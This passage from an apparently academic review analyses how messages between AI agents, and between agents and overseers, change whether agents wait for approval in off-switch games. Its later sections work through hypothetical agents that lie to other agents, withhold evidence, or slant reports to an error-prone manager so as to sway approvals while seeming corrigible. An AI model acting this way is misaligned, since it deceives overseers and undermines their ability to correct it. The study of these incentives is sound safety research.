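If agents deal with each other repeatedly, the specific penalty might arise without anyone designing it. Farrell and Rabin note that an invitation to collude would be self-signalling if the punishment for cheating left the cheater sufficiently worse off than if it had never proposed the deal. The same should hold for a promise to wait, provided the other side can see whether the agent waited and the two will meet again.

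Credible talk can also help agents to coordinate on acting. Suppose that each side in the cyber crisis game got 7 if both acted, with the other payoffs unchanged. Joint waiting and joint action would both still be equilibria. But "I will act" would now be self-committing and self-signalling, and by Farrell and Rabin's argument, the agents would coordinate on joint action because both prefer it. The equilibrium that is better for the agents need not be the corrigible one.

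### How much confidence a message must create

A message does not have to make the listener certain. Let p be the probability that an agent assigns to the other side waiting. In the original cyber crisis game, its expected payoffs are

- **wait**: 6p + 2(1 − p)
- **act**: 4p + 3(1 − p)

Waiting is better if p is above 1/3. By the same calculation, hunting stag in Aumann's stag hunt is better only if the hunter is more than 7/8 sure that the other hunter will too.

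Game theorists use two concepts to compare equilibria of this kind. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, an equilibrium is risk dominant if each player's action in it is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. For the hunters, hunting stag is payoff dominant but hunting rabbits is risk dominant. In the cyber crisis game, joint waiting is payoff dominant, and it is also risk dominant because the required confidence is below one half.

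Game theorists disagree on whether payoff dominance or risk dominance should take priority. Harsanyi and Selten, who introduced risk dominance, gave priority to payoff dominance in games like these. Charness reports that Harsanyi later changed his position, partly because of Aumann's argument, and relied on risk dominance alone.

In the cyber crisis game, then, an agent with no idea what the other side will do should wait even if it hears nothing. The agents need to talk only if they start out pessimistic. They do in the crisis Agrawal and colleagues describe, where the developers make conservative assumptions about their adversaries, so each system expects the other to act.

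A hypothetical calculation shows how honest the speakers would need to be. Suppose that a listener initially gives the speaker a 20% chance of waiting. Every speaker that means to wait says so, and a fraction r of those that mean to act say the same. After hearing "I will wait", the listener should put the chance at

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8r).

If all the speakers that mean to act lie, r is 1 and the chance is still 20%, which is Aumann's case. But if fewer than half of them lie, the chance exceeds 1/3 and the listener should wait. In the stag hunt, the same listener would need fewer than about 4% of them to lie. Aumann's objection applies to both games, but the listener in the cyber crisis game can tolerate far more lying.

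### Experiments with people

Economists have tested Aumann's objection in the laboratory. In each game below, a player chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option pays the most if both players choose it and less, often nothing, if only one does. Choosing the risky option corresponds to waiting in the cyber crisis game.

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) compared one-way announcements, two-way announcements and silence. In one of its games, the safe option paid 800 points whatever the other player did, and the risky option paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. In the second half of the 22 rounds, no silent pairs reached the better outcome, compared with 53% of pairs with one-way announcements and 90% with two-way announcements. This is good evidence that talk can get players to choose the risky option, but it doesn't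 test Aumann's objection, because players who intended to play safe got 800 whatever the other player did and so had nothing to gain by misleading them.

In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) recruited 160 people in Manchester to play ten rounds, each against a different opponent. Half played the game just described. The others played a version in which the safe option paid 700 if both players chose it and 900 if the other player took the risk, so every player stood to gain from the opponent taking the risk. In the sessions with communication, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose", and were told that they did not have to keep to it.

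Without talk, people behaved similarly in both games and mostly played safe. With talk, they made similar announcements in both, usually of the risky option. When both players announced the risky option, both then chose it in 137 of 148 cases in the first game but only 32 of 130 in the second. Talk also increased mismatches in the second game, from 27% of outcomes to 47%, because some players took the risk and others did not.

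These results support Aumann's explanation, but not his stronger conclusion that talk cannot have any effect. Even in the second game, people chose the risky option significantly more often after talking than without talking.

Charness obtained much better results with the same kind of incentive in a study of 252 people in Barcelona. In most of the sessions that allowed communication, one player in each pair sent a written note saying "I intend to play" one of the two options before both players chose. All three sets of payoffs gave a player who meant to choose the safe option a reason to announce the risky one. Senders announced the risky option 95% of the time, and both players then chose it in 282 of 315 cases.

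The next table gives the share of pairs in which both players chose the risky option. "Tempting" marks the games to which Aumann's objection applies. The required confidence follows from the payoffs.

| Experiment | Who spoke | Confidence needed | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | one player | 80% | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | both | 80% | 0% | 90% |
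| Clark and colleagues, same payoffs | both | 80% | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, tempting | both | 88% | 6% | 19% |
| Charness, three tempting games | one player | 67% to 88% | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, tempting, sender chose before writing | one player | 86% | 13% | 38% |

Charness also tried the payoffs of Clark and colleagues' tempting game with one-way notes, and 84% of pairs reached the better outcome, compared with 19% in Manchester, so the payoffs cannot explain the gap. Charness reaches no firm conclusion, but suggests that announcements may be harder to interpret when both players make them at once, that a handwritten note may be more credible than a message on a screen, or that the two groups may have expected different things of their partners.

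The last of these possibilities fits the theory well, because people in each city had a reason to carry on as they were. Given how others behaved in the tempting game, a player in Manchester earned the most by promising to take the risk and then playing safe, while a player in Barcelona earned the most by making the same promise and keeping it.

The results also gave some support to Farrell's point about timing. In one set of sessions, senders had to choose before they wrote the note, and receivers knew this. The share of pairs reaching the better outcome fell to 38%. The six groups of players differed widely: two took the risk almost every time, two soon played safe almost every time, and two remained mixed. With so few groups, the most conservative statistical test could not distinguish these results from those of sessions without notes.

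Making announcements self-signalling did not guarantee a good outcome either. Clark and colleagues ran a third game in which the safe option paid 900 if both players chose it and 700 if only one did, so even a player who meant to play safe wanted the other to know it. Players mostly kept their agreements, but only about half of the announcements were for the risky option, and play settled on the safe one. This was probably because the better outcome paid only 1,000, too little above 900 to justify much risk. In the cyber crisis game, joint waiting pays twice as much as joint action, so an agent with credible messages would have a much better reason to propose it.

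The listener also needs less confidence in the speaker in the cyber crisis game than in any of these games. In Clark and colleagues' tempting game, only 45% of the people who announced the risky option chose it, which was far too few to justify trusting them. But a listener in the cyber crisis game that gave the speaker a 45% chance of waiting would do best to wait. People may dislike breaking their word, and AI agents need not share that dislike, so the 45% figure may not apply to them.

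### When a believed promise is worth breaking

Unlike all these games, the advertising game has no equilibrium in which the players do what they promised. Suppose agent 1, which controls the campaign with 40% of the budget, says "I will wait", and agent 2 believes it. Agent 2's best response is to wait. But agent 1 then expects 0.41 from acting and 0.39 from waiting, so it breaks its promise.

A promise by agent 2 to wait fails one step later. If agent 1 believes it, agent 1 acts, and agent 2 then does better by acting too. Neither agent's announcement is self-committing, however it is worded. Talking doesn't change the payoffs, so both acting is still the only equilibrium, even if both agents sincerely regret it.

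The best-known game with this structure is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Charness included one as a check. Each player got 90 if both cooperated and 70 if both cheated, and a player who cheated a cooperator got 120. Of the senders' 90 notes, 71 promised cooperation, but the senders kept only 7 of those promises. So the Barcelona players evidently did not keep their word in the other games merely because they had written it down.

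Discussing an attractive outcome that is not an equilibrium can even make coordination harder. Farrell and Rabin mention an experiment in which many players announced choices that were neither self-committing nor self-signalling, apparently hoping for a payoff that no equilibrium offered. Those players coordinated much less well with two-way talk than with one-way talk.

Agent 1 would gain only about 0.02 by breaking a promise to wait, whereas cheating a cooperator in Charness's dilemma raised a player's payoff by a third. A modest incentive would therefore make the promise worth keeping. With a charge of 0.05 for launching a campaign without approval, joint waiting is an equilibrium, so "I will wait" is self-committing for both agents.

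A promise to wait is still not self-signalling. Even if agent 1 intended to act, it would prefer agent 2 to wait, since it would expect a payoff of 0.36 if agent 2 waited and −0.15 if agent 2 acted. It would therefore promise to wait whatever it intended. The same is true of agent 2. The charge makes Aumann's objection apply to the advertising game, and agent 1 needs a confidence of about one half, which is higher than in the cyber crisis game.

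With the rounded payoffs in the matrix, announcements can make a difference only if the charge is between about 0.02 and 0.07. If the charge were lower, agent 1 would break a promise that agent 2 believed, and if it were higher, both agents would wait even without talking.

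## Sharing information honestly can raise or lower deference

Agents can tell each other what they have found out, as well as what they intend to do. Even if these reports are honest and everyone knows it, they may lead to less waiting. An agent waits because it is unsure and expects the overseer to know better, and another agent's report may remove its doubt.

### Evidence that agrees

Suppose two agents are considering the same action and each has tested it separately. Neither had any opinion beforehand (a flat prior), and each now has a best estimate of 0.48 with a standard deviation of 1. The overseer has β = 1, so the threshold for waiting, σ²/2β, is 0.5, and each agent would wait if it were deciding alone.

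The agents then exchange results and average their estimates, which halves the variance because the estimates are independent and equally precise. Both agents still expect acting to be worth 0.48, but the variance is now 0.5, which lowers the threshold to 0.25 and the value of waiting from 0.49 to 0.40. Neither agent would now wait. This example and the other pooling examples below are calculations from the Gaussian threshold, not published results.

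The calculation extends to any number of agents with independent and equally precise estimates. After pooling, they wait if and only if

|μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ| ≤ σ²/2β,

where σ is the standard deviation each had before. The old threshold now applies to the sum of their estimates. Ten agents that each expect only 0.06 are far inside the threshold of 0.5 individually, but their estimates add up to 0.6, so none of them would wait after a full exchange. The evidence accumulates while the overseer's error rate stays the same.

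Sharing opposite findings raises deference. Alone, an agent with an estimate of 0.6 would act without approval, and one with an estimate of −0.6 would switch itself off. Their estimates sum to zero, so both would wait after sharing them.

Before hearing the other agent's report, an agent with an estimate of 0.48 can calculate that afterwards it will still wait with a probability of about 22%, act with about 63%, and switch itself off with about 15%. It should still want to hear the report, because doing so raises its expected payoff from 0.49 to about 0.60. In this example, honest sharing makes the agents better informed and, most of the time, less deferential.

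This assumes that the two tests were independent. If both agents had read the same test report, they would learn nothing new from the exchange and should keep waiting. Two copies of one model with access to the same documents are probably closer to this case, and they would become overconfident if they counted each other's agreement as independent evidence.

### Evidence that conflicts

In the advertising game, each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. Both launch without approval because each fears that the manager might run only the other campaign. Suppose these opinions come from separate, equally reliable market tests, and the agents share their estimates. Combining the estimates of 0.48 and −0.48 gives each campaign's value a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5.

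The agents now have the same beliefs, so one number per cell is enough:

| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | act | wait | off |
|---|---|---|---|
| act | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| wait | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| off | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

Each agent does best by waiting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to wait, even if they can choose at random. Neither agent now has a reason to pre-empt the manager, because neither thinks the other campaign is worse.

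This result does not depend on the means cancelling exactly. Both agents acted because each considered its own campaign the better one, which cannot happen when they share the same beliefs. Other failures are still possible. If the pooled evidence favoured campaign 1 by more than 0.3 and agent 1 acted, agent 2 would rather scrap its campaign than wait.

A partial exchange may not be enough. Suppose each agent reports only on its own campaign. Agent 1 then expects 0.48 from campaign 1 and 0 from campaign 2, and agent 2 expects the reverse. Each still rates its own campaign higher, and by the marginal contribution principle, both acting is still an equilibrium. Agent 2 is only just above its threshold (0.288 against 0.27), so a little more evidence about its own campaign might lead it to wait.

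### Agents that simply disagree

Pooling makes sense only if the agents' opinions differ because they have seen different evidence. Economists call this the common prior assumption, which means that the agents would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information.

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and the probabilities they now assign to an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If one person's probability differed, the other would have to treat the difference as a sign of evidence not yet taken into account.

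The agents' beliefs in the advertising game do not satisfy this conclusion. Agent 1 gives campaign 1 a 68% chance of being profitable and agent 2 gives it 32%, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that these beliefs are common knowledge. The agents therefore cannot have a common prior. The pooling example changes the model by assuming that the beliefs rest on evidence the agents have not yet shared.

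Mailath and Samuelson (2020), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, likewise conclude that different information alone cannot explain lasting disagreement among people, which must have another source, such as different ideas about how the world works. AI agents from two developers could easily differ in this way, for example if one had learned from data in which advertising is usually profitable and the other from data in which it isn't. If each attributes the other's opinion to bias, an honest exchange of opinions changes neither agent's mind, and both still act.

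They could escape that outcome without agreeing completely, as long as each was modestly willing to suspect its own bias. Once each agent has moved its estimates about a fifth of the way towards the other's, while remaining as uncertain as before, both acting is no longer an equilibrium, and both waiting is the only pure equilibrium.

It also matters whether agents exchange conclusions or evidence. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies two agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their current probabilities and revising them. If each agent's information has only finitely many possible values, they eventually agree. They may repeat the same conflicting numbers for many rounds before either agent revises, and the probability they settle on may differ from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence.

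Agents can learn more by sharing their evidence than by sharing only their conclusions. Suppose two agents are about to connect two software components, each of which uses format X or format Y with equal probability. Each agent has inspected one component. The connection is worth 1 if the formats match and −1 if they don't. If the agents share only their probability of a match, both say 50%. They agree but learn nothing, so they have good reason to wait for the overseer. If each instead says which format it found, they know whether the formats match and don't need approval. In the Gaussian examples, a mean and a standard deviation convey everything an agent has learned, so sharing conclusions is as informative as sharing evidence.

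### When the overseer lacks information too

So far the overseer has known what every action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption. It models one human and one AI, so it does not directly describe messages between AI agents. The human and the AI each see part of the situation. Both want the same outcome, the human reasons perfectly, and asking for approval carries no penalty.

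In the main example, an AI assistant has a piece of code for deleting files on the human's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The code is written for one of the two versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Human's system ↓ / Code → | for 1.0 | for 2.0 |
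|---|---|---|
| version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human has to decide without knowing which code it is. Approval is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the human refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so the human approves. The average payoff over all four combinations is 1.

They can do better if the AI runs the code for version 1.0 immediately and asks the human only about the code for version 2.0. The human's decisions stay the same, but the payoff rises to 7/4 because the right code now runs on version 1.0. Garber and colleagues point out that the human can now infer from being asked that the code is for version 2.0, which would not be possible if the AI always asked.

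If either side can tell the other what it sees, they can run the code exactly when it fits, and the payoff rises to 2. This payoff is the same whichever side reports, but who decides can change. If the AI reports the code type, it can always wait and let the human make an informed decision, whereas if the human reports the version, the AI can act without ever asking, running the code when it fits and switching itself off when it doesn't.

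Garber and colleagues prove in general that if the AI can send enough different messages to report everything it sees, some best policy has it always wait for the human's decision. The human then knows everything the AI knows and can safely be left to decide. If instead the human can send enough different messages to report everything they see, some best policy has the AI never wait, because the AI then knows everything the human knows.

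If the human and the AI tell each other everything, the payoffs are the same whether the AI defers or decides for itself. This depends on the human judging perfectly and on seeking approval not lowering the payoff. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, a fully informed AI with the same goals does better by deciding for itself.

### Why one extra message can reduce waiting

Adding messages never lowers the best payoff that the human and the AI can achieve together, because they can always ignore the messages and act as before. This argument requires shared goals. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* describes a game between an attacker and a defender in which an AI that knows the defender's private type and can reveal it publicly leaves the defender worse off, on average, than having no AI.

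*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) explains that the AI cannot credibly promise to stay silent, because it has a reason to speak once it knows the type.

Allowing more messages has a less predictable effect on waiting than on payoffs. Garber and colleagues constructed a family of games in which the AI always waits if it can send no messages, almost never waits if it can choose between two, and again always waits if it can choose among three. With their published payoffs, always waiting does equally well in the two-message case. The figures below use 1.5 instead of 1 for one payoff, which breaks the tie.

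The AI sees one of three situations. Two are rare, with probability p each, and the third is common. The human sees one of four equally likely situations. Each entry in the table is the payoff from acting, multiplied by the probability of what the AI sees:

| Human sees ↓ / AI sees → | rare case 1 | rare case 2 | common case |
|---|---|---|---|
| situation 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| situation 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
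| situation 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| situation 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The value of a policy is the sum of the entries in which the action goes ahead, divided by four.

- **No messages:** The AI always waits, and the human approves only in situation 4. The entries add up to 30. If the AI acted by itself in the common case, they would add up to 29.5.
- **Two messages:** The AI uses one message for each rare case and acts without asking in the common case. The total is 39.5. If it always waited, the common case would have to share a message with a rare one, and the total would be at most 39.
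- **Three messages:** Each case has its own message, the AI always waits, and the total is 41.5.

With p = 1%, the AI waits 100%, 2% and 100% of the time. Two messages are enough to tell the human which rare case has come up, but only if the AI doesn't ask in the common case, so it asks only in the rare ones. In general, a new message lets the AI and the human carry out the action in combinations of circumstances that they could not single out before, and the best of these may require the AI to wait more or less often.

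Better information can have the same effect without any messages. In a variant of the file game, the AI always waits when the human sees only whether the system is version 1 or version 2. When the human can also tell 1.0 from 1.1, under the best policy the AI runs one type of code without asking. Giving the AI less information can also make it wait less often, so keeping it ignorant isn't generally safer. In another example, an assistant that fixes bugs waits when it sees few or some bugs and acts when it sees many. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few.

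Garber and colleagues built these games to show that the effects are possible, and they leave open how often the effects arise in practice. The games show that better communication does not always make an AI more deferential, but they are not evidence that an extra message usually reduces waiting.

### Requests that the human does not understand

In the file game, the human knows what it means when the AI asks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) examines what happens when the human doesn't know this. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item off a high shelf at speed, and its sensors show that the shelf bracket is failing. The retrieval is worth −840 to the operator if the bracket is bad and 430 if it is sound. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is bad, which makes the retrieval worth 49 on average.

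If the operator infers nothing from a request for approval, they will approve the retrieval. Asking costs 100 and would achieve nothing, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack collapses. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, the operator would respond to a request by stopping the retrieval. The robot shares the operator's goals in both cases, so the accident happens because they lack a convention about what a request means.

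This suggests a drawback to making AI systems ask about everything. Tong notes that requests are more informative when they are rare. If an AI asks every time, the human has more chances to intervene but less reason to look closely, unless the AI also says what it has found.

### When messages are costly

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies messages from a human to an AI. The human reports some preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better, and the AI uses them to estimate what the human likes. The AI then considers a new recipe and can go ahead with it, do nothing or let the human decide.

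If messages carry no penalty and the human never errs, the original off-switch result holds, and even a robot that is certain of the human's preferences loses nothing by deferring. Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for each message, including the extra one needed to hand over the decision. With this penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. An uncertain robot defers only if it expects the human's judgement to be worth more than the penalty.

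Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep the off switch working should not penalise messaging. Their model supports this only for messages that ask for approval, because only that penalty discourages deference. The penalty for preferences already reported is the same whatever the robot does next, so it doesn't affect the robot's choice. Benavoli and colleagues also treat a robot that goes ahead without asking as one that has disabled its off switch, which is a strong assumption, since a person might still be able to stop it.

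In the pooling example, before the exchange, each agent gains only about 0.007 by waiting, so almost any penalty for asking would make it act instead of waiting. If the overseer were faultless, the agent would accept a penalty of up to 0.20 per decision before pooling, but only about 0.10 after pooling with another agent that had found the same.

Reports of preferences also make the robot more confident, so how it handles its remaining uncertainty is important. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 decisions, each after 30 imperfect reports of preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

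### What a channel should carry, and to whom

If deference is the aim, it is safest for the agents to share information with the overseer. This does not make the agents any surer of themselves, and it may make the overseer a better judge. In the advertising game, a sufficiently reliable manager removes the equilibrium in which both agents act. The two agents that became too confident by pooling information would wait again if β fell from 1 to 0.52. Whether reports would reduce β that much is an empirical question. In the model, β measures mistakes by an overseer who already knows the values, and too many reports could make such mistakes more common.

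Agents should also be able to send the overseer enough information to distinguish cases that call for different decisions. If a short summary doesn't distinguish a common, harmless case from a rare, dangerous one, the AI may do better not to ask about the common one. Agents should therefore send their findings, not just a recommendation or a request for approval.

Messages between agents need more care. They help when agents hold opposed views based on different evidence, as in the advertising game, where the agents should exchange evidence about both campaigns. But when the agents' independent findings agree, exchanging them removes the doubt that kept the agents waiting. A designer cannot allow only the helpful reports without knowing what they contain, but could send every report to the overseer as well, so that the agents do not become better informed than the overseer.

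An AI tends to wait for approval less often when the human gives it information, but people will often want to share information anyway because an assistant that knows what they want is more useful. Fewer requests for approval are therefore predictable and don't indicate a fault. If the human and the AI share the same goals, they are an improvement. Garber and colleagues caution that the payoffs in a model may leave out part of what people care about, so an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise those payoffs could still do harm.

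A designer who wants an AI to defer regardless of what it and the human each know may have to change the AI's goals instead of its messages. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes this approach, specifying a small set of utility functions that guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game.

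## Why an agent would misrepresent

In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, all agents share the same payoff. A lie that led to a worse outcome would hurt the liar as much as anyone else, so it is not obvious why any agent would lie.

### Why shared goals and shared beliefs favour honesty

Suppose the agents have the same payoffs and prior, and their messages can convey all their evidence. A joint plan specifies what each agent will say and do for any evidence it might have. Consider the plan with the highest expected payoff.

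This plan can always use truthful messages without changing the outcome. If it has the agents speak in code or say false things, they can report their evidence truthfully instead. The listener then works out which message the original plan would have produced and makes the same choice.

No agent can gain by departing from the plan either. If agent 1 expected to do better by lying about some piece of evidence, a plan that included the lie would have a higher expected payoff for everyone, because the agents have the same payoffs and the same prior. But then the original plan would not have been the best one. Wolitzky (2024) gives the corresponding result for one speaker and one listener in *Lecture 4*, an MIT lecture on cheap talk. If the two have the same interests, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything.

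The argument shows that honesty can be an equilibrium, but the babbling equilibrium also survives. It also doesn't show that the agents will wait, because honest reports can make them confident enough to act. But it does narrow the reasons an agent might lie. The agent may assign different probabilities from its listener, want something different, or expect the listener to respond badly to the truth.

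### Lying to an agent that is thought to be mistaken

Dable-Heath and colleagues note that agents can conflict even when they all want what the human wants, because they may hold different beliefs about what that is. The agents in the advertising game disagree in this way about their campaigns, so both launch without approval.

Suppose the agents' beliefs are no longer common knowledge. Agent 1 might have run a private test of campaign 2, and agent 2 will believe whatever agent 1 reports about it. The following figures are calculated from the model's formulas and are not published results.

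If agent 1 acts, agent 2's marginal contribution is 0.6(u₂ − u₁), and with both variances held at 1, its threshold for waiting is still 0.36. Agent 2 expects −0.48 from campaign 1. If it expects m from campaign 2, it acts only while

0.6(m + 0.48) > 0.36, or m > 0.12.

Agent 2 starts with m = 0.48. If a false report from Agent 1 lowers m to 0.12, Agent 2 is willing to wait, and below 0.12 it strictly prefers to wait. Agent 1 does not believe its own report, so its estimates don't change, and by those estimates the payoff rises from −0.10 to 0.41.

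Since the payoff is common, agent 1 thinks the lie benefits agent 2 just as much. By agent 2's original estimates, however, the change lowers the payoff from 0.10 to 0.03. An agent that lies for this reason is not hostile, and instructing it to care about the other agent's payoff would not stop it, because it already cares about it.

Agent 1 would gain even more from a bigger lie. If the report pushed m below −1.08, agent 2 would scrap its campaign, which agent 1 values at 0.48. The manager would then have no say over either campaign.

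Agent 2 could lie too. If it persuaded agent 1 that campaign 1 was worth slightly less than −0.08, waiting would be agent 1's best choice whatever agent 2 did. Agent 2 would then wait as well, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.10 to 0.40. The lie would produce a corrigible equilibrium, which no promise could do in this game. Honesty between agents can therefore conflict with deference to the overseer, so a designer who wants both can't require only one of them.

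Holding the variances at 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but a believable test would also make agent 2 more certain. If agent 2 gives the reported test as much weight as its own opinion, its variance for campaign 2 falls to 0.5, and agent 2 stops acting if the reported value is −0.54 or lower. Agent 1's sincere opinion of campaign 2 is −0.48, so to stop agent 2 from acting, it would only have to present that opinion as a test result and lower it by at least 0.06.

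*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, roughly, when two agents have different priors, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to its own view. Agent 1 expects a real test to lower agent 2's estimate from 0.48 to 0 on average, while agent 2 expects its estimate to stay at 0.48 on average. Both should therefore welcome the test. But by agent 1's reckoning, the result has only about a 48% chance of stopping agent 2 from acting, whereas a lie would certainly stop agent 2 if it were believed. If the result is slightly too favourable to campaign 2, agent 1 has a reason to change it.

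### Withholding evidence from someone who disagrees

Agents that cannot fake evidence may still choose what to show. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser and a decision maker who want the same thing but start with different opinions. The decision maker picks a number, and both do best if it matches an unknown true value. The adviser may find a noisy measurement of that value, which it can show or withhold but cannot alter.

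Suppose the decision maker's initial estimate is 0, the adviser's is 1, and the measurement is as reliable as either estimate. If the adviser reveals a measurement s, the decision maker chooses s/2. The adviser would prefer s/2 + 0.5, because it still gives some weight to its own initial estimate. The measurement reduces their disagreement from 1 to 0.5.

If the adviser has a 50% chance of finding a measurement, Che and Kartik's equations imply that it hides results between about −2.3 and −0.3. It shows results above this range because they support its opinion well enough, and results below it because they are so extreme that even the adviser wants the decision maker to know.

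The decision maker understands this and treats silence as a bad sign, so it chooses about −0.15 after hearing nothing. Che and Kartik call this the prejudicial effect. It also hurts an adviser that really found nothing, because silence moves the decision further from what that adviser thinks is right.

At this stage, a difference of opinion has the same effect as a difference in goals. The adviser in the example hides the same results as one that shares the decision maker's opinion but always wants a number 0.5 higher. But as measurements become more precise, the conflict due to opinion shrinks towards zero, while the conflict due to goals remains. More reliable tests would therefore give agents that differ only in opinion less reason to hide results.

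Disagreement also has an advantage, because an adviser that expects the evidence to prove it right will work harder to find some. The prejudicial effect gives it another reason not to return without evidence. Che and Kartik prove that a decision maker who can choose among advisers does better with one who disagrees at least slightly than with one who fully agrees. A designer who removed every difference of opinion between agents might get franker reports but less investigation.

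Che and Kartik also sketch a version in which the adviser can falsify a measurement at a cost. The adviser distorts more when the disagreement is larger and when the evidence is less precise, and the decision maker then gives the adviser's report less weight.

### Agents with different goals

It is optimistic to assume that agents share the same payoffs. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that AI agents will often act for particular people, and that problems of trust and deception arise when interests only partly coincide. Even a measure meant to encourage waiting can make the agents' interests diverge. If the firm penalises an agent for launching a campaign without approval, that agent has a reason to hide the launch that the others don't share.

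Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can credibly say when its goals differ from the listener's. Suppose a manager must decide what share of a budget to give to a campaign. The right share, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the agent knows it. The manager wants to choose θ, but the agent wants θ + b, perhaps because its developer earns a commission on spending. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the share chosen and the share they want.

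Let b be 0.1. If the manager believed exact figures, an agent that knew the right share was 0.5 would report 0.6. If the manager learned to subtract 0.1, the agent would report 0.7. No exact figure can be credible, because the agent could always gain by raising it slightly.

A vague message can be credible. Suppose the agent can say only "low" or "high", and says "low" if θ is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The manager responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. An agent that knows the right share is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. With a lower θ the agent prefers the response to "low", and with a higher θ it prefers the response to "high", so it has no reason to lie. Saying "high" when θ is low would raise the response from 0.15 to 0.65, which is too much for an agent that wants only 0.1 more than it should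 get.

The split is uneven because the agent is tempted to misreport in only one direction. Saying "low" goes against its interest, so that message can be fairly precise, while "high" has to cover a wide range. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) shows that, in general, the split between two messages is at 0.5 − 2b. At b = 0.25 the lower range vanishes and the agent can convey nothing.

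With a smaller bias, more messages are possible. Wolitzky derives a condition that makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. At b = 0.1, three ranges would differ by 0.4 each and could not fit between 0 and 1, so two is the maximum. The same condition gives the other rows of this table, where the typical error is the root mean square of the manager's mistakes:

| Agent's bias b | Most ranges it can distinguish | Manager's typical error |
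|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

If an agent's goals differ from the manager's by one percentage point, its reports can distinguish only seven levels of budget, so even a small conflict makes them much less precise. The agent's average loss is the manager's plus b², where b is the difference between their goals, so both would be better off if the agent could commit to reporting exact figures.

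The numbers depend on the uniform distribution and the squared losses. The damage also depends on what the agent is reporting. Wolitzky gives an example with only a few possible states, where a speaker with a small bias can still be truthful because it cannot shade the truth "just a bit". If the right share could only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, an agent with b = 0.1 would report it honestly, since the smallest lie would overshoot what it wants. Yes-or-no facts, such as whether a test passed, should therefore be easier to communicate than estimates on a continuous scale.

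Comparisons can also be credible when absolute claims are not. Wolitzky describes Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model of a seller who has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The seller would call both excellent regardless of their quality, so the buyer learns nothing from praise. But the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, an agent that wanted one of its two proposals approved, and didn't care which, could still rank them honestly.

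Aybas and Callander (2024) argue that advice from a biased expert need not lose precision. In what they call complex environments, they find an equilibrium in which the expert communicates efficiently. However, the expert has no need to deceive in that equilibrium because it also holds the power, so the result offers little reassurance to an overseer.

### Slanting what the overseer hears

In the off-switch model, the overseer knows what every action is worth, so nothing the agents say can affect the decision. Real overseers rely partly on what agents tell them. An agent that expects the overseer to make mistakes may then have a reason to slant its account, even if it shares the overseer's goals.

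Agrawal and colleagues do not study this, but a small change to their model shows the effect. Suppose an agent waiting for approval can attach an enthusiastic note that makes the manager treat a campaign worth u as if it were worth u + 1. As before, the agent's estimate is 0.48 and σ = β = 1.

The note raises the value of waiting from 0.49 to 0.52 for the agent. It raises the chance that the manager approves a campaign worth 1 from 73% to 88%, but it also raises the chance that she approves one worth −1 from 27% to 50%. The agent accepts the extra bad approvals because it thinks its campaign is more likely to be good than bad. The incentive to slant comes entirely from the manager's errors. If she made none, the note could only do harm, since it would lead her to approve some campaigns that lose money.

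The opening argument for honesty relied on the listener making the best use of the truth. This manager does not, so an agent that shares its goals may try to compensate by misrepresenting what it knows.

Slanting can also make agents appear more corrigible. An agent with an estimate of 0.55 would normally act, since waiting is worth only 0.53. If it can attach the note, waiting is worth about 0.58, so it waits. Corrigibility measured by how often agents ask for approval would rise, although this agent asks only because it can influence the answer. The agent would satisfy the definition of corrigibility in the off-switch game but not the 2015 criteria of Soares and colleagues, which forbid manipulating the programmers.

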